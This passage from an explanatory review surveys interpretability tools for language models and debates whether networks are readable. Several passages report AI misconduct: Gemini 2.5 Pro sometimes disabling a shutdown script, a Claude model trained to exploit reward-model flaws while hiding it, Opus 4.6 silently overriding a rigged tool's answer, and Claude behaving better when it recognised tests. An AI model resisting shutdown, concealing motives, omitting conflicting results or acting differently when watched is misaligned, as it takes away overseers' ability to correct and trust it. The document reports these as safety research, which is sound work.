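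A newer method, *ScopeSAE* (2026), handles several layers in one training run. It uses about twice as much compute as running a standard single-layer SAE, and this does not grow with the number of SAEs it replaces. A run on layers 3 to 11 of Llama-3.2-1B took 7.9 hours on one A800 GPU, with about 100 million tokens.

### Cheaper cross-layer transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues built their attribution graphs with cross-layer transcoders, which take extra compute because each layer needs a separate decoder for its own block and every later one. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models.

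*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) presents open software that makes this training more practical. It demonstrates the software on Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers and 2,048 dimensions, using 65,536 features per layer. Each encoder or decoder matrix has about 134 million weights. Ordinary transcoders would need 16 encoders and 16 decoders, or 4.3 billion weights. A cross-layer transcoder needs 16 encoders and 16 + 15 + … + 1 = 136 decoders, or 20.4 billion weights.

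The software reduces three costs:

- **Storage.** It saves activations so that they can be reused, but stores each number in 8 bits and compresses the files. This cut the storage for 300 million tokens from about 20 terabytes to about 4, although the 8-bit format introduced a reconstruction error of 12.5%.
- **Computation.** Most features are inactive on any given token, so multiplying all of them by the decoders wastes effort. Once few enough are active, the software looks up only the decoder weights it needs. With dictionaries of this size, the lookup becomes faster below about 100 active features, a level that training reached about a third of the way through.
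- **Memory.** Each GPU holds some of the features and computes their part of the output, and the software adds the parts together. No single GPU has to hold the whole transcoder.

Training took 17 hours on eight H100s, or 136 GPU-hours. CLT-Forge can also collect the strongest examples for every feature in a single pass over the text and have a language model describe them. This should avoid much of the labelling cost in the Gemma estimate.

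The transcoders are still approximate, explaining about 70–80% of the variance across GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, similar to earlier work. Draye and colleagues say that cross-layer transcoders still take substantial resources to train and analyse. One billion parameters is small for a current language model, and a model with twice as many layers would need about four times as many decoders.

### Software for reaching activations

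Before training any of these dictionaries, researchers need code that can read and change a model's activations. Different models use different names for the same parts. In the widely used Hugging Face library, for example, the sixth layer is `transformer.h.5` in GPT-2 and `model.layers.5` in Llama. TransformerLens, an interpretability library, uses `blocks.5` for both, so one script can run on many models.

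TransformerLens originally rewrote each model's calculations in its own code. Adding a new model design therefore took a lot of rewriting and checking, according to a funding proposal on Manifund. The library's migration guide says that any difference from the Hugging Face version could also cause hidden bugs. A researcher could then end up explaining the copy's behaviour instead of the original's.

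TransformerLens 3.0, released in April 2026 after more than a year of work, keeps each model's original code and puts an adapter around it. The adapter gives each part of the model a standard name and converts its activations to a standard shape. For instance, some models compute queries, keys and values in one operation, and TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* describes how the adapter separates them. According to TransformerLens (2026), this version supports 48 architectures and 9,000 models.

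Using standard names can still require changing how a model runs. For the Apertus models, the TransformerLens documentation of supported architectures describes switching the original model to "eager" attention, which makes the attention weights available to researchers. Faster implementations often don't store these weights. Eager attention gives the same result as these implementations in theory, but rounding can cause small differences, and it is usually slower and uses more memory.

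NNsight and similar libraries also attach to the original code, but they usually keep each model's own names. This makes an unfamiliar model easier to work with, but researchers have to adapt their scripts for each design. Prisma provides similar tools for vision models. Uniform names are most useful for comparing many models, while working directly with the original code is safer when small numerical differences matter.

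A dictionary can depend on these software choices too. To use the transcoders in *Gemma Scope* (2024), researchers must move a learned scaling step from the normalisation into the next block's weights. If the scaling factors are 2 and 0.5, an activation of (1,1) with this change would be (2,0.5) without it. The model's output is the same either way, but without the change the transcoder would receive the wrong input. Google supplied code to make the change.

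### How long tools take to appear

Four collections give a rough idea of the delay between a model's release and a broad set of dictionaries for it:

| Model | Model released | Dictionaries released | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | July 2024 | 1 month |
| Llama-3.1-8B | July 2024 | October 2024 | 3 months |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | December 2025 | 9 months |
| Qwen3 | Spring 2025 | May 2026 | 12 months |

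The lag depends partly on who builds the tools. Google made both Gemma 2 and Gemma Scope, so it could start work before the model was public. Early access doesn't guarantee a short lag, though, because Google also had it for Gemma 3 and Alibaba had it for Qwen3, and the tools for those models took longer. The later collections are also larger, and four examples are too few to show that the lag is growing.

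Computing time alone doesn't explain these delays, at least for small models. Yang and colleagues trained transcoders for every layer of Gemma-3-4B in under three days, and Draye and colleagues needed less than one day for a 1-billion-parameter model. Once the software works, a well-equipped group can build its own dictionary quickly. Much of the remaining time presumably goes into adapting software, testing settings, checking results and deciding whether a model is worth the effort.

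Labels for an SAE's features can arrive later than the SAE itself. Goodfire released SAEs for two Llama models in *Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features, added automated labels for the 70B model's SAE only in a later autumn update. Until then, a researcher could run the SAE but had to find labels elsewhere or work out what its features meant.

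## Shared tools, automated analysis and models designed to be readable

Researchers have tried three main ways to reduce the work of rebuilding tools. They share tools between models, have AI agents do the analysis, or train models that are easier to interpret.

### One dictionary for several models

Universal Sparse Autoencoders, a method from 2025, learn a single dictionary of features for several models. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but they all use the same features. At each training step, one model's encoder turns its activations on an input into features, and the decoders use those features to reconstruct the activations of every model. If two models represent French along different directions, the dictionary can still list French once, with a direction for each model. This method can compute a feature from one model's activations, whereas a crosscoder needs activations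 from all the models.

The developers demonstrated the method on three image encoders. A fourth model would still need its own encoder and decoder, so sharing the dictionary reduces the work of labelling more than the work of training.

Another approach is to train separate SAEs and look for matching features afterwards. Researchers at Fudan University did this in 2024 for Mamba and a transformer, both with under 200 million parameters. They ran the same text through both models and correlated each feature's activations in one model with those of every feature in the other. For example, a feature with activations of 0, 2, 0 and 4 on four tokens correlates perfectly with one that has 0, 1, 0 and 2. Many features had a close counterpart in the other model, but a high correlation only means that two features respond to the same text. The swap of recurrent blocks between Qwen and Granite is stronger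 evidence of a shared mechanism, because the borrowed block had to work inside the other model.

### Describing an activation in words

Even a shared dictionary needs labels. Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) use ordinary English in place of a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), most of them at Anthropic, introduced the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An NLA has two parts, both made from copies of the model under study:

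1. The *verbaliser* receives a fixed prompt in which the activation replaces the vector of one token. It writes a description of four or five short snippets.
2. The *reconstructor* is a copy that stops at the layer the activation came from. It reads only the description, and a learned linear map turns its last vector into an estimate of the activation.

Training minimises the error ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the real activation and ĥ is the estimate. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, which rewards lower error. If the verbaliser writes four descriptions of one activation, with errors of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, training makes the first more likely and the last less likely.

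Untrained copies can't do this, because they have never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The group first asked Claude Opus 4.5 to read snippets of text and guess what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each one. They trained both copies on these guesses, after which the copies explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to 60–80%. Reducing the error doesn't require readable text, so the group also added a penalty that kept the verbaliser close to its original writing style.

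Blasi Núñez and colleagues, who tested this tool on fine-tuned models, also checked whether its descriptions follow arithmetic on activations. In the classic example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the one for "woman" should give something close to "queen". Across about 30,000 such combinations, the descriptions named the expected word 80–87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted word. The descriptions therefore depend on the content of the vector, at least for single words.

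### What audits with NLAs found

Anthropic has used NLAs to audit models before release. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The NLA descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, and before anything in the prompt pointed to it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data, and then found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language.

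In another case, the user asked Opus 4.6 to work out a sum with a tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492. The model reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning that the tool had returned a different one. The descriptions suggested that it had calculated 491 in advance and relied on that, and an attribution graph supported this.

For a more controlled test, the group used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit supposed flaws in reward models while hiding that it was doing so. An AI agent had to discover this motive without access to the training data. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent succeeded in 12–15% of attempts with an NLA and in less than 3% without one, even when it had other interpretability tools. SAEs revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive behind them.

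That is a large relative improvement, but at least 85% of the audits still failed. The result depended on which layer the NLA read. The output of NLAs trained on a later layer, two-thirds of the way through the model, mentioned specific biases but not the motive. When the agent could search the pretraining documents, which described the flaws, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing.

Anthropic also used NLAs to estimate how often Claude suspects that it is being tested. The NLA descriptions indicated suspicion on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with under 1% of ordinary conversations. The rate changed as expected when Anthropic made test prompts more realistic, or steered the model towards or away from the idea of a test.

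Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and normal use. But they point out that a state representing artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would track the same difference, so the experiments don't establish that the model believes it is being tested.

### False descriptions that still reconstruct well

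Šekrst and Geld's broader objection is that a description can identify an activation without explaining it. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "tea" for every activation about French and "coffee" for every one about law. The reconstructor could learn this code and rebuild the activations, although both descriptions would be false. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes the related point that the training score compares the reconstruction with a single activation, so it doesn't require a description to rule out other accounts of that activation.

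*How robust are natural language autoencoders* compared two NLAs trained on Qwen2.5-7B, one in the usual way and one starting from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false. After reinforcement learning, the first explained 70% of the variance and the second 68%, yet 99.3% of the second NLA's claims about the text were implausible.

The ordinary NLA was also mostly wrong, which makes the comparison less dramatic. Only 21% of its claims were plausible before reinforcement learning, and 7.6% afterwards. The false descriptions also usually quoted the last word of the text correctly, and the researchers suspect that this provided much of the information needed for reconstruction. An NLA that started from only the final paragraph of each description, which covers the last word, still explained 67% of the variance.

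Training does remove some kinds of error. When the researchers added a sentence about destroying Carthage to every starting description, the sentence disappeared within 100 steps. Descriptions have a length limit, and a sentence that never changes takes up space without carrying information about the activation. A false claim that varies with the text can carry such information, so training is less likely to remove it.

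NLAs for stronger models seem more accurate, but not accurate enough to take literally. For Opus 4.6, the text supported 64% of the NLA's claims about theme, 28% of those about named people or things, and 24% of those about details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend looking for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens. They could measure accuracy only for claims about the text. The reason to use an NLA is to learn about the model's reasoning, but there are no known answers to check those claims against.

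In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried to make the descriptions more truthful. For the last 50 training steps, they added a reward for claims that a second model could verify. This substantially improved accuracy, but using the reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. They also let the natural language autoencoder (NLA) read 28 layers instead of one, along with a summary of earlier positions. Together, the changes improved results on most of their tests on Qwen3-8B.

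More training did not always help. All the tests improved in the first 100 steps, but descriptions later became less likely to mention the method behind a mathematical answer or to reveal when a book was written, even though reconstruction was still improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that such facts may contribute little to reconstruction, so the verbaliser replaces them with facts that contribute more.

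One result suggests that NLAs can find information a model has but can't report. Qwen3-8B guessed a writer's native language more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the essay itself. An auditor may find it easier to give the essay to another model, though, since Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen at guessing from the essay alone.

NLAs also need a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 GPUs, or about 576 GPU-hours. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation, so covering a 10,000-token conversation means generating about five million tokens. Bazzani and Mossing reduced this number by averaging the activations over a stretch of text. Averaging helped detect invented facts, which affected every token in a passage, but hid a secret word that was readable at only a few positions.

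### Asking questions about an activation

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, took a more direct approach. An *activation oracle* is a copy of a model that a researcher can question about an activation, for example "Is this a positive sentiment?". The activation v enters near the start of the network, where the oracle adds it to the vector h of a placeholder token:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

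Dividing by the length of v and multiplying by the length of h gives every activation the same relative strength, whichever layer it came from. The group trained oracles on about a million examples with known answers. Some examples were questions about the instructions a model had received, some were yes-or-no questions about a text, and in the rest the oracle had to give the words just before or after the activation.

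This takes much less compute than training an NLA because it updates only a low-rank adapter. Training took 10 GPU-hours for Qwen3-8B and 90 for Llama-3.3-70B. The oracles also worked on fine-tuned versions of a model without further training. On models fine-tuned to hide a secret word, they found the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. General chat made up 90% of these models' fine-tuning data, so the result is less likely to depend on the unusually obvious traces that narrow training can leave.

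An oracle may rebuild the original text from the activation and answer from that. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes this as one reason oracles are hard to evaluate, since a person could have read the text without one. To rule this out, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues taught models facts about invented people, then gave oracles the activations from a prompt that contained only a person's name. Oracles for the open models correctly named attributes such as the person's favourite food about 14% of the time, so they could extract information that was not in the text, but not reliably.

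Oracles always give an answer, even when they have little basis for one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also built oracles, and found that rewording a question could change the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. A question can also suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks whether the model thinks the user is Russian, the oracle may say yes because that sounds plausible, whereas an NLA that mentions Russian does so without a question suggesting it. However, an NLA may never mention the property a researcher cares about.

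### Reading several models with one decoder

Both methods normally use a copy of the model to read its own activations. *Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) instead trains one language model as a shared decoder to read the activations of several others. A small adapter converts each model's activations into vectors that the decoder can use, much as the connecting module in a vision-language model converts an image.

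A decoder's ability to read activations transfers surprisingly well between models. With a new adapter, a decoder tuned on Llama activations read those of Qwen3-4B as accurately as one tuned on Qwen itself. Its answers had an overlap of 0.260 with the reference answers, compared with 0.254 for the Qwen-tuned decoder. But each layer needs its own adapter, and adapters start by learning to reproduce the input text. The test questions are also about that text, so the results don't show whether the decoder can find information that isn't in it.

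### The Jacobian lens

The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, is a simpler shared tool that uses no second language model. Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. Like the logit lens, it turns an activation into a list of words. The logit lens assumes that a concept has the same direction in the middle of the network as at the end, but the J-lens corrects for the changes that later layers usually make.

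The Jacobian is a matrix that gives the effect of a small change at one layer on the final residual stream. The researchers calculated it on 1,000 prompts and averaged the results, including the effects on later positions:

J = average of ∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)

scores = W · norm(J · h)

W holds the output directions of all the words in the vocabulary, and norm is the model's usual rescaling, which this example leaves out. Suppose later layers usually turn (1,0) into (0,2), and the output direction for "Texas" is (0,1). For an activation of (1,0), the logit lens gives "Texas" a score of 0, while the J-lens first converts the activation to (0,2) and gives "Texas" a score of 2.

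Averaging over many prompts is meant to separate what the model could say about a concept from what it does with that concept in one context. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens returned words for a face in an image, a bug in a piece of code and the function of a protein from its sequence. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) argues that the directions the J-lens finds act as a "global workspace", a limited set of concepts that the model can report and reason with, and compares this set to the small part of brain activity that people can consciously access.

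The basic lens finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the network. A word it can read may also play no part in the answer. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) tested this on Gemma-3-4B with questions such as the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The state was readable both at the city's name and at the position where the answer begins. Swapping in another state at the city's name could redirect the answer 92–98% of the time, but the model did not use the state at the second position.

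J-lens directions also worked better for some kinds of concept than for others. Swapping one country's direction for another's changed the answer to the new country's capital in 73% of cases. Similar swaps almost never worked for antonyms or translations, but replacing the whole activation worked 80–88% of the time, so the activation contained information that the lens could not isolate. Zahedi and colleagues found that words with many meanings tended to do worst, which makes sense for a method that averages over contexts.

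### What each tool needs for a new model

None of these tools works on an unrelated model without some new fitting, but the amount varies a great deal.

| Tool | What an unrelated model needs | Largest models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Universal Sparse Autoencoders | A new encoder and decoder | Three image encoders |
| NLA | Two newly trained copies of the model | Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview |
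| Activation oracle | A new adapter on a copy of the model | Llama-3.3-70B, and later Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Universal Activation Verbalizer | A new adapter for each layer | Yi-1.5-34B |
| J-lens | One matrix per layer, calculated from about 1,000 prompts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |

The J-lens is the easiest to rebuild. For Gemma-3-4B, its matrices contain about 220 million numbers in total, less than a hundredth as many as the transcoders that Yang and colleagues trained for the same model. Lenses are already public for every size of Gemma 3.

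Researchers have applied these tools to larger models than most SAEs and transcoders, but size is only one kind of complexity. Anthropic does not publish Claude's architecture, so its results don't show whether the tools work with expert routing or recurrent layers. The tools should run on such models, since both designs keep a residual stream. In models with hyper-connections, researchers would first have to decide which stream to read.

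### Agents that propose and test explanations

AI agents can take over some of the work that remains. MAIA, an early example from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 2024, studies neurons in image models. It guesses what a neuron responds to, generates or edits pictures to test the guess, measures the neuron's activation and revises its description. Its descriptions were often about as good as those of human experimenters. But MAIA sometimes favoured evidence for its first guess or drew conclusions from too few pictures, so it still needed supervision.

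SAGE applies a similar loop to SAE features in language models. It proposes several explanations for a feature, writes texts that should distinguish them and keeps the explanations that survive. This should produce better labels than a list of the strongest examples. Lamsiyah and colleagues count a label as well supported only if it also holds for near misses, which are texts that resemble those that activate the feature but should not activate it themselves. They also cite experiments in which SAEs for models with random weights scored about as well on automated measures as SAEs for trained models. A high automated score is therefore weak evidence unless it is compared with the score for a model with random weights.

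A newer system, CHIVE, explains a model's behaviour without looking inside it. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) ran models on tens of thousands of prompts, 30 times each. An AI investigator picks an unexpected behaviour and runs 5 to 15 experiments, each time editing the prompt and measuring how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge checks whether the results support the explanation.

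In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong range for the function call `randomNum(10, 2)` in 26 of 30 responses. Its answer was 2 to 9, but the call returns numbers from 2 to 11. The function's parameters were named `max` and `min`. When the investigator renamed them `a` and `b`, the error appeared in only 1 of 30 responses, so Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of the arithmetic. An investigation like this costs about one or two dollars.

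The researchers expect many of CHIVE's written explanations to be partly wrong or to miss an important cause, so they treat only the measured effects of the edits as ground truth. Before using the data, they filtered out edits that change several things at once and behaviours that vary with almost any change of wording.

They then used CHIVE to test other interpretability tools. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 was given a conversation and a proposed edit and had to predict whether the edit would change the behaviour. It could also consult an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE. None of the three made its predictions more accurate than reading the conversation alone. The result was the same with agents based on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the agent used each tool.

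The tools nearly always mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but seldom how they were connected. When an edit changed the behaviour, the NLA explicitly described the cause in only 0.6% of cases. This fits the tools' training, since they are trained to report what an activation contains. The agent was not allowed to change activations, so the test did not cover activation patching or steering. The results suggest that success at finding hidden motives in specially trained models may not carry over to ordinary behaviour.

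CHIVE works on much more complex models than the other tools in this section. The researchers ran it on Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, which has 397 billion parameters and combines recurrent layers, attention and expert routing. CHIVE needs only a prompt and a response, so it works regardless of the model's design. For the same reason, it can identify the words that led to an error but not the mechanism that produced the error.

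### Transformers with very few connections

The third response is to design the model to be easier to interpret. In November 2025, researchers at OpenAI published transformers in which nearly all the weights are zero. Each neuron is connected to only a few dimensions of the residual stream, rather than to all of them as in an ordinary transformer. After each training update, the procedure keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the others to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remains.

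The models learned to predict Python code. For simple tasks, such as closing quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark, the group searched for the smallest set of components, or circuit, that could still perform the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks is small enough to describe in full. One neuron in the first layer detects any quotation mark, and another distinguishes double marks from single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's output to the end of the text. The model then predicts the matching mark. This explanation doesn't require labelling thousands of features or training a substitute model.

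The researchers estimated that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, partly because current chips gain little efficiency from zeros scattered through a matrix. Larger models offered a better trade-off between ability and readable circuits, but the group had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond a few tens of millions of non-zero weights. MoE-X and Monet, which rely on experts instead, lose much less performance.

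A sparse model could still be useful if it helped explain an ordinary one. The OpenAI group therefore trained sparse models alongside existing dense ones, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at each layer. A researcher can change a readable neuron in the sparse model, translate that change into the dense model and see whether the dense model responds as predicted. The first results were promising but preliminary, and came from small models on simple tasks. As with transcoders, the explanation applies to the dense model only to the extent that both models compute the answer in the same way.

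## Whether complexity is what slows the field

Shared tools, automated analysis and readable designs would help most if the variety of models were a large part of the problem. Whether it is depends partly on what "slows" means. It could mean that researchers make fewer discoveries, that their discoveries stop applying when developers replace the model, or that their discoveries cover a smaller share of the system people use.

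A feature dictionary describes one version of one model, so findings would go out of date even if every model were a dense transformer. New designs add to the work because researchers may have to adapt the method as well as retrain the dictionary. Complexity more visibly limits how much of a model is covered. The attribution graphs for the image generator FLUX left out 41 of its 57 blocks, and the graphs for Gemma started only after the vision encoder had run.

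There is less evidence that the number of discoveries is falling. Lamsiyah and colleagues reviewed 138 studies of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) in language processing alone. But researchers can publish more every year and still explain a shrinking share of the systems in use.

Complexity can make AI models harder to understand without being the main reason researchers understand them so poorly. If it were the main reason, researchers should understand ordinary text models well. Suppose they could explain 10% of what a text model does, and adding images halved this to 5%. Removing the images would recover only 5 percentage points and leave 90% of what the text model does unexplained.

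### What researchers know about simple text models

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) studied a transformer with only one layer. They wanted to use its weights to describe how one feature affects another in every context, not just on one prompt. Superposition makes this difficult even when every feature has a clear meaning, because the features share the limited dimensions of the residual stream.

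For example, suppose a feature for French text writes along (1,0) and a feature for chemical formulas reads along (0.6,0.8). The virtual weight between them is 0.6, which looks like a strong connection. But if French text and chemical formulas never appear together, the connection does nothing useful and exists only because the two directions overlap. Turner and colleagues call such connections *interference weights*. Anthropic had earlier found many virtual weights in Claude 3.5 Haiku between features that were never active together across millions of tokens. This problem does not come from images, experts or recurrent layers.

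SAEs have also had disappointing results on practical tasks. In March 2025, Google DeepMind announced that it was giving them lower priority. According to AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), a critical commentary, SAEs had done worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' requests.

The DeepMind team had expected a classifier built from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe, but Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) later reported in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that this mostly turned out to be false. SAEs also did poorly at making models forget selected knowledge. They were more useful for finding things nobody had thought to look for, such as features that indicate whether a model knows facts about a particular person or place.

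The team thinks it would have learned this sooner with better tests. For much of 2024, it measured progress by how accurately SAEs reconstructed activations. A perfect reconstruction would be very valuable, but nobody knew what a somewhat smaller error would let researchers do.

The survey by Lamsiyah and colleagues gives a more mixed picture, in which the value of an SAE depends heavily on the task and on the alternative. One benchmark steers Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an ordinary dense transformer, to answer in a chosen language. A simple way to find a steering direction is to subtract one average activation from another:

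v = average(h in the chosen language) − average(h in other languages)

This method scored 84.5 on a combined measure of language and relevance when applied to the residual stream, and 42.3 when applied to SAE features. The two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. In another experiment, intervening on sentiment circuits in Gemma 2 2B raised the F1 score for classifying film reviews by 37 points with one prompt wording and by 3 points with another.

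Researchers can misidentify a mechanism even when their intervention succeeds. Suppose the first number in an activation records whether a review is positive, but the model's output depends only on the second number, which is normally zero. The activation is (1,0) for a positive review and (−1,0) for a negative one. If a researcher replaces only the negative activation's component along the diagonal direction (1,1) with the positive activation's component, (−1,0) becomes (0,1). The output changes, so the direction appears to carry the model's judgement of sentiment. But the output changed because the patch altered the second number, a pathway the model does not normally use. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a published demonstration of this problem.

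A commentary in AI Frontiers argues that trying to explain models from their smallest parts is probably misguided. An advanced model's weights take up terabytes, so any explanation short enough for a person to follow must leave out a lot, including the unusual cases in which safety problems often arise. The commentary cites a months-long study of DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, in which the components researchers had identified performed less well when the task's format changed slightly.

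This argument is also about complexity, but it concerns the number of interacting parts, which is already enormous in a text-only transformer. It also seems too strong, because an engineer who wants to know why a model gave one wrong answer doesn't need a summary of all its weights.

### The case that networks are already readable

The field may also be slow because researchers misread the early evidence and built tools for the wrong problem. Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. One well-known neuron was active for both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, which researchers took as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together.

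*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, a 2023 study, found that neither larger models nor larger datasets made image models easier to interpret. It collected more than 130,000 responses from people tested on 767 units, such as neurons, across nine models. None of the state-of-the-art models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old, and the latest generation appeared to be harder.

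In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher who had helped develop methods for studying neurons while at OpenAI, gave a much more hopeful account in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay he describes as a working hypothesis. He now thinks the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (Newsroom America, 2026).

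Cammarata also revisited the last layer of InceptionV1, where he and his colleagues had originally found almost no interpretable neurons. He attributes this to flaws in the architecture, made worse by weak interpretability tools. He reports that with improvements that later became standard, and the same model size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret and the rest of the network is broadly readable too. If he is right, some design changes that developers made for other reasons also make models easier to understand.

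Cammarata's result and the 2023 study do not directly contradict each other. The study compared existing models that differed in many ways, while Cammarata kept size and data constant. The two may also have used different standards for calling a neuron interpretable.

The essay similarly claims that researchers can now understand most neurons in language models with up to trillions of parameters. The headline of DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) gives the share of neurons with an explainable function as 90%. Open models of that size, such as Kimi K3, tend to use expert routing, so if the claim holds for them, routing has not stopped researchers from understanding most of their neurons.

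Cammarata proposes using AI agents to run large numbers of experiments that test explanations of neurons and circuits, because no group of people could examine millions of neurons by hand. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a technical companion to the essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used agents to write descriptions of neurons, then tested the descriptions in several ways, including simulating a neuron's activations and creating inputs for it. They conclude that neurons are sparse, predictable and possible to describe concisely, though some have more than one role. A neuron for Colorado, for instance, had a rare second role involving tornadoes.

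### Looking at what a neuron adds

Part of the earlier confusion may come from labelling neurons only by the text that activates them. Many current language models use *SwiGLU* neurons, which multiply two readings of the residual stream x:

activation = swish(g · x) × (u · x)

The neuron then adds its activation times a fixed vector w to the stream. The swish function lets large positive values through and nearly blocks negative ones, so the first reading works as a gate. The second reading can be positive or negative, so the same neuron can add a positive multiple of w in one context and a negative multiple in another, and the two may mean quite different things.

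*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) gives an example from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One neuron is active in a prompt about a password-cracking tool and in a prompt about the author of the fourth Gospel. These topics seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron promotes the word "John", because the tool is called John the Ripper. An automated description of what activates the neuron did not mention John.

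Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output also kept roughly the same meaning when they moved it to most other layers. Facts were still spread across neurons, so they usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

Neurons can be readable without being better tools. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers chose neurons by what activates them and what they add. These neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but better than keyword searches. They steered models about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Neurons also need no dictionary, which would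 remove much of the work of starting again with each new model.

### Replies to Cammarata

Several researchers were unconvinced by the essay, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand*, which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University said that the essay was little more than a hunch and did not make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings are understood by anyone, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the outlook for interpretability.

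Hilton's 0.01% and the headline's 90% measure different things, so they are less contradictory than they look. A researcher could describe every neuron correctly and still not know how the neurons work together. A group of 1,000 neurons contains 499,500 pairs, before counting larger combinations. Cammarata acknowledges that how much combinations matter is still an open question. In the work on neurons for French text, removing one such neuron from a large model had little effect, which suggests that combinations matter a good deal.

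Whether Cammarata or his critics are right, images, expert routing and recurrent layers are not the main reason that researchers understand so little about text models. His view implies that researchers struggled with simple models because they misunderstood them and had poor tools, while his critics' view implies that simple models are still mostly unexplained.

### What the laboratories choose to study

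Research priorities could also slow some kinds of progress. In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced that the DeepMind team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It would instead choose problems that matter for making advanced AI safe, test its progress on concrete tasks and start with the simplest method that might work.

They gave several reasons. Recent models show more of the behaviour that safety researchers want to study, such as recognising tests. Progress towards complete explanations had been disappointing, and most existing methods struggled with large models, complicated environments, agents and long chains of thought. The obstacles they listed to complete explanations included features spread over several layers, the persistent errors of learned dictionaries, later layers that compensate when a researcher removes something, and models' growing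 reliance on random sampling, long conversations and tools.

Complexity is among DeepMind's reasons, but mainly complexity in how people use models. The listed obstacles don't include images, expert routing or recurrent layers. A dense text transformer that runs for hours and calls many tools would present most of the same problems.

The team's own examples show why it finds simple methods attractive. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down, the researchers read its written reasoning and found confusion about which of two instructions took priority. They did not need to look at the model's activations. After they changed the prompt to say that shutdown came first, the model always complied.

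A second example did use activations. Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, partly because the model recognised that it was being tested. The researchers calculated a direction for this awareness from a single pair of contrasting prompts. When they subtracted it from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Methods based on SAEs did no better than this simple method.

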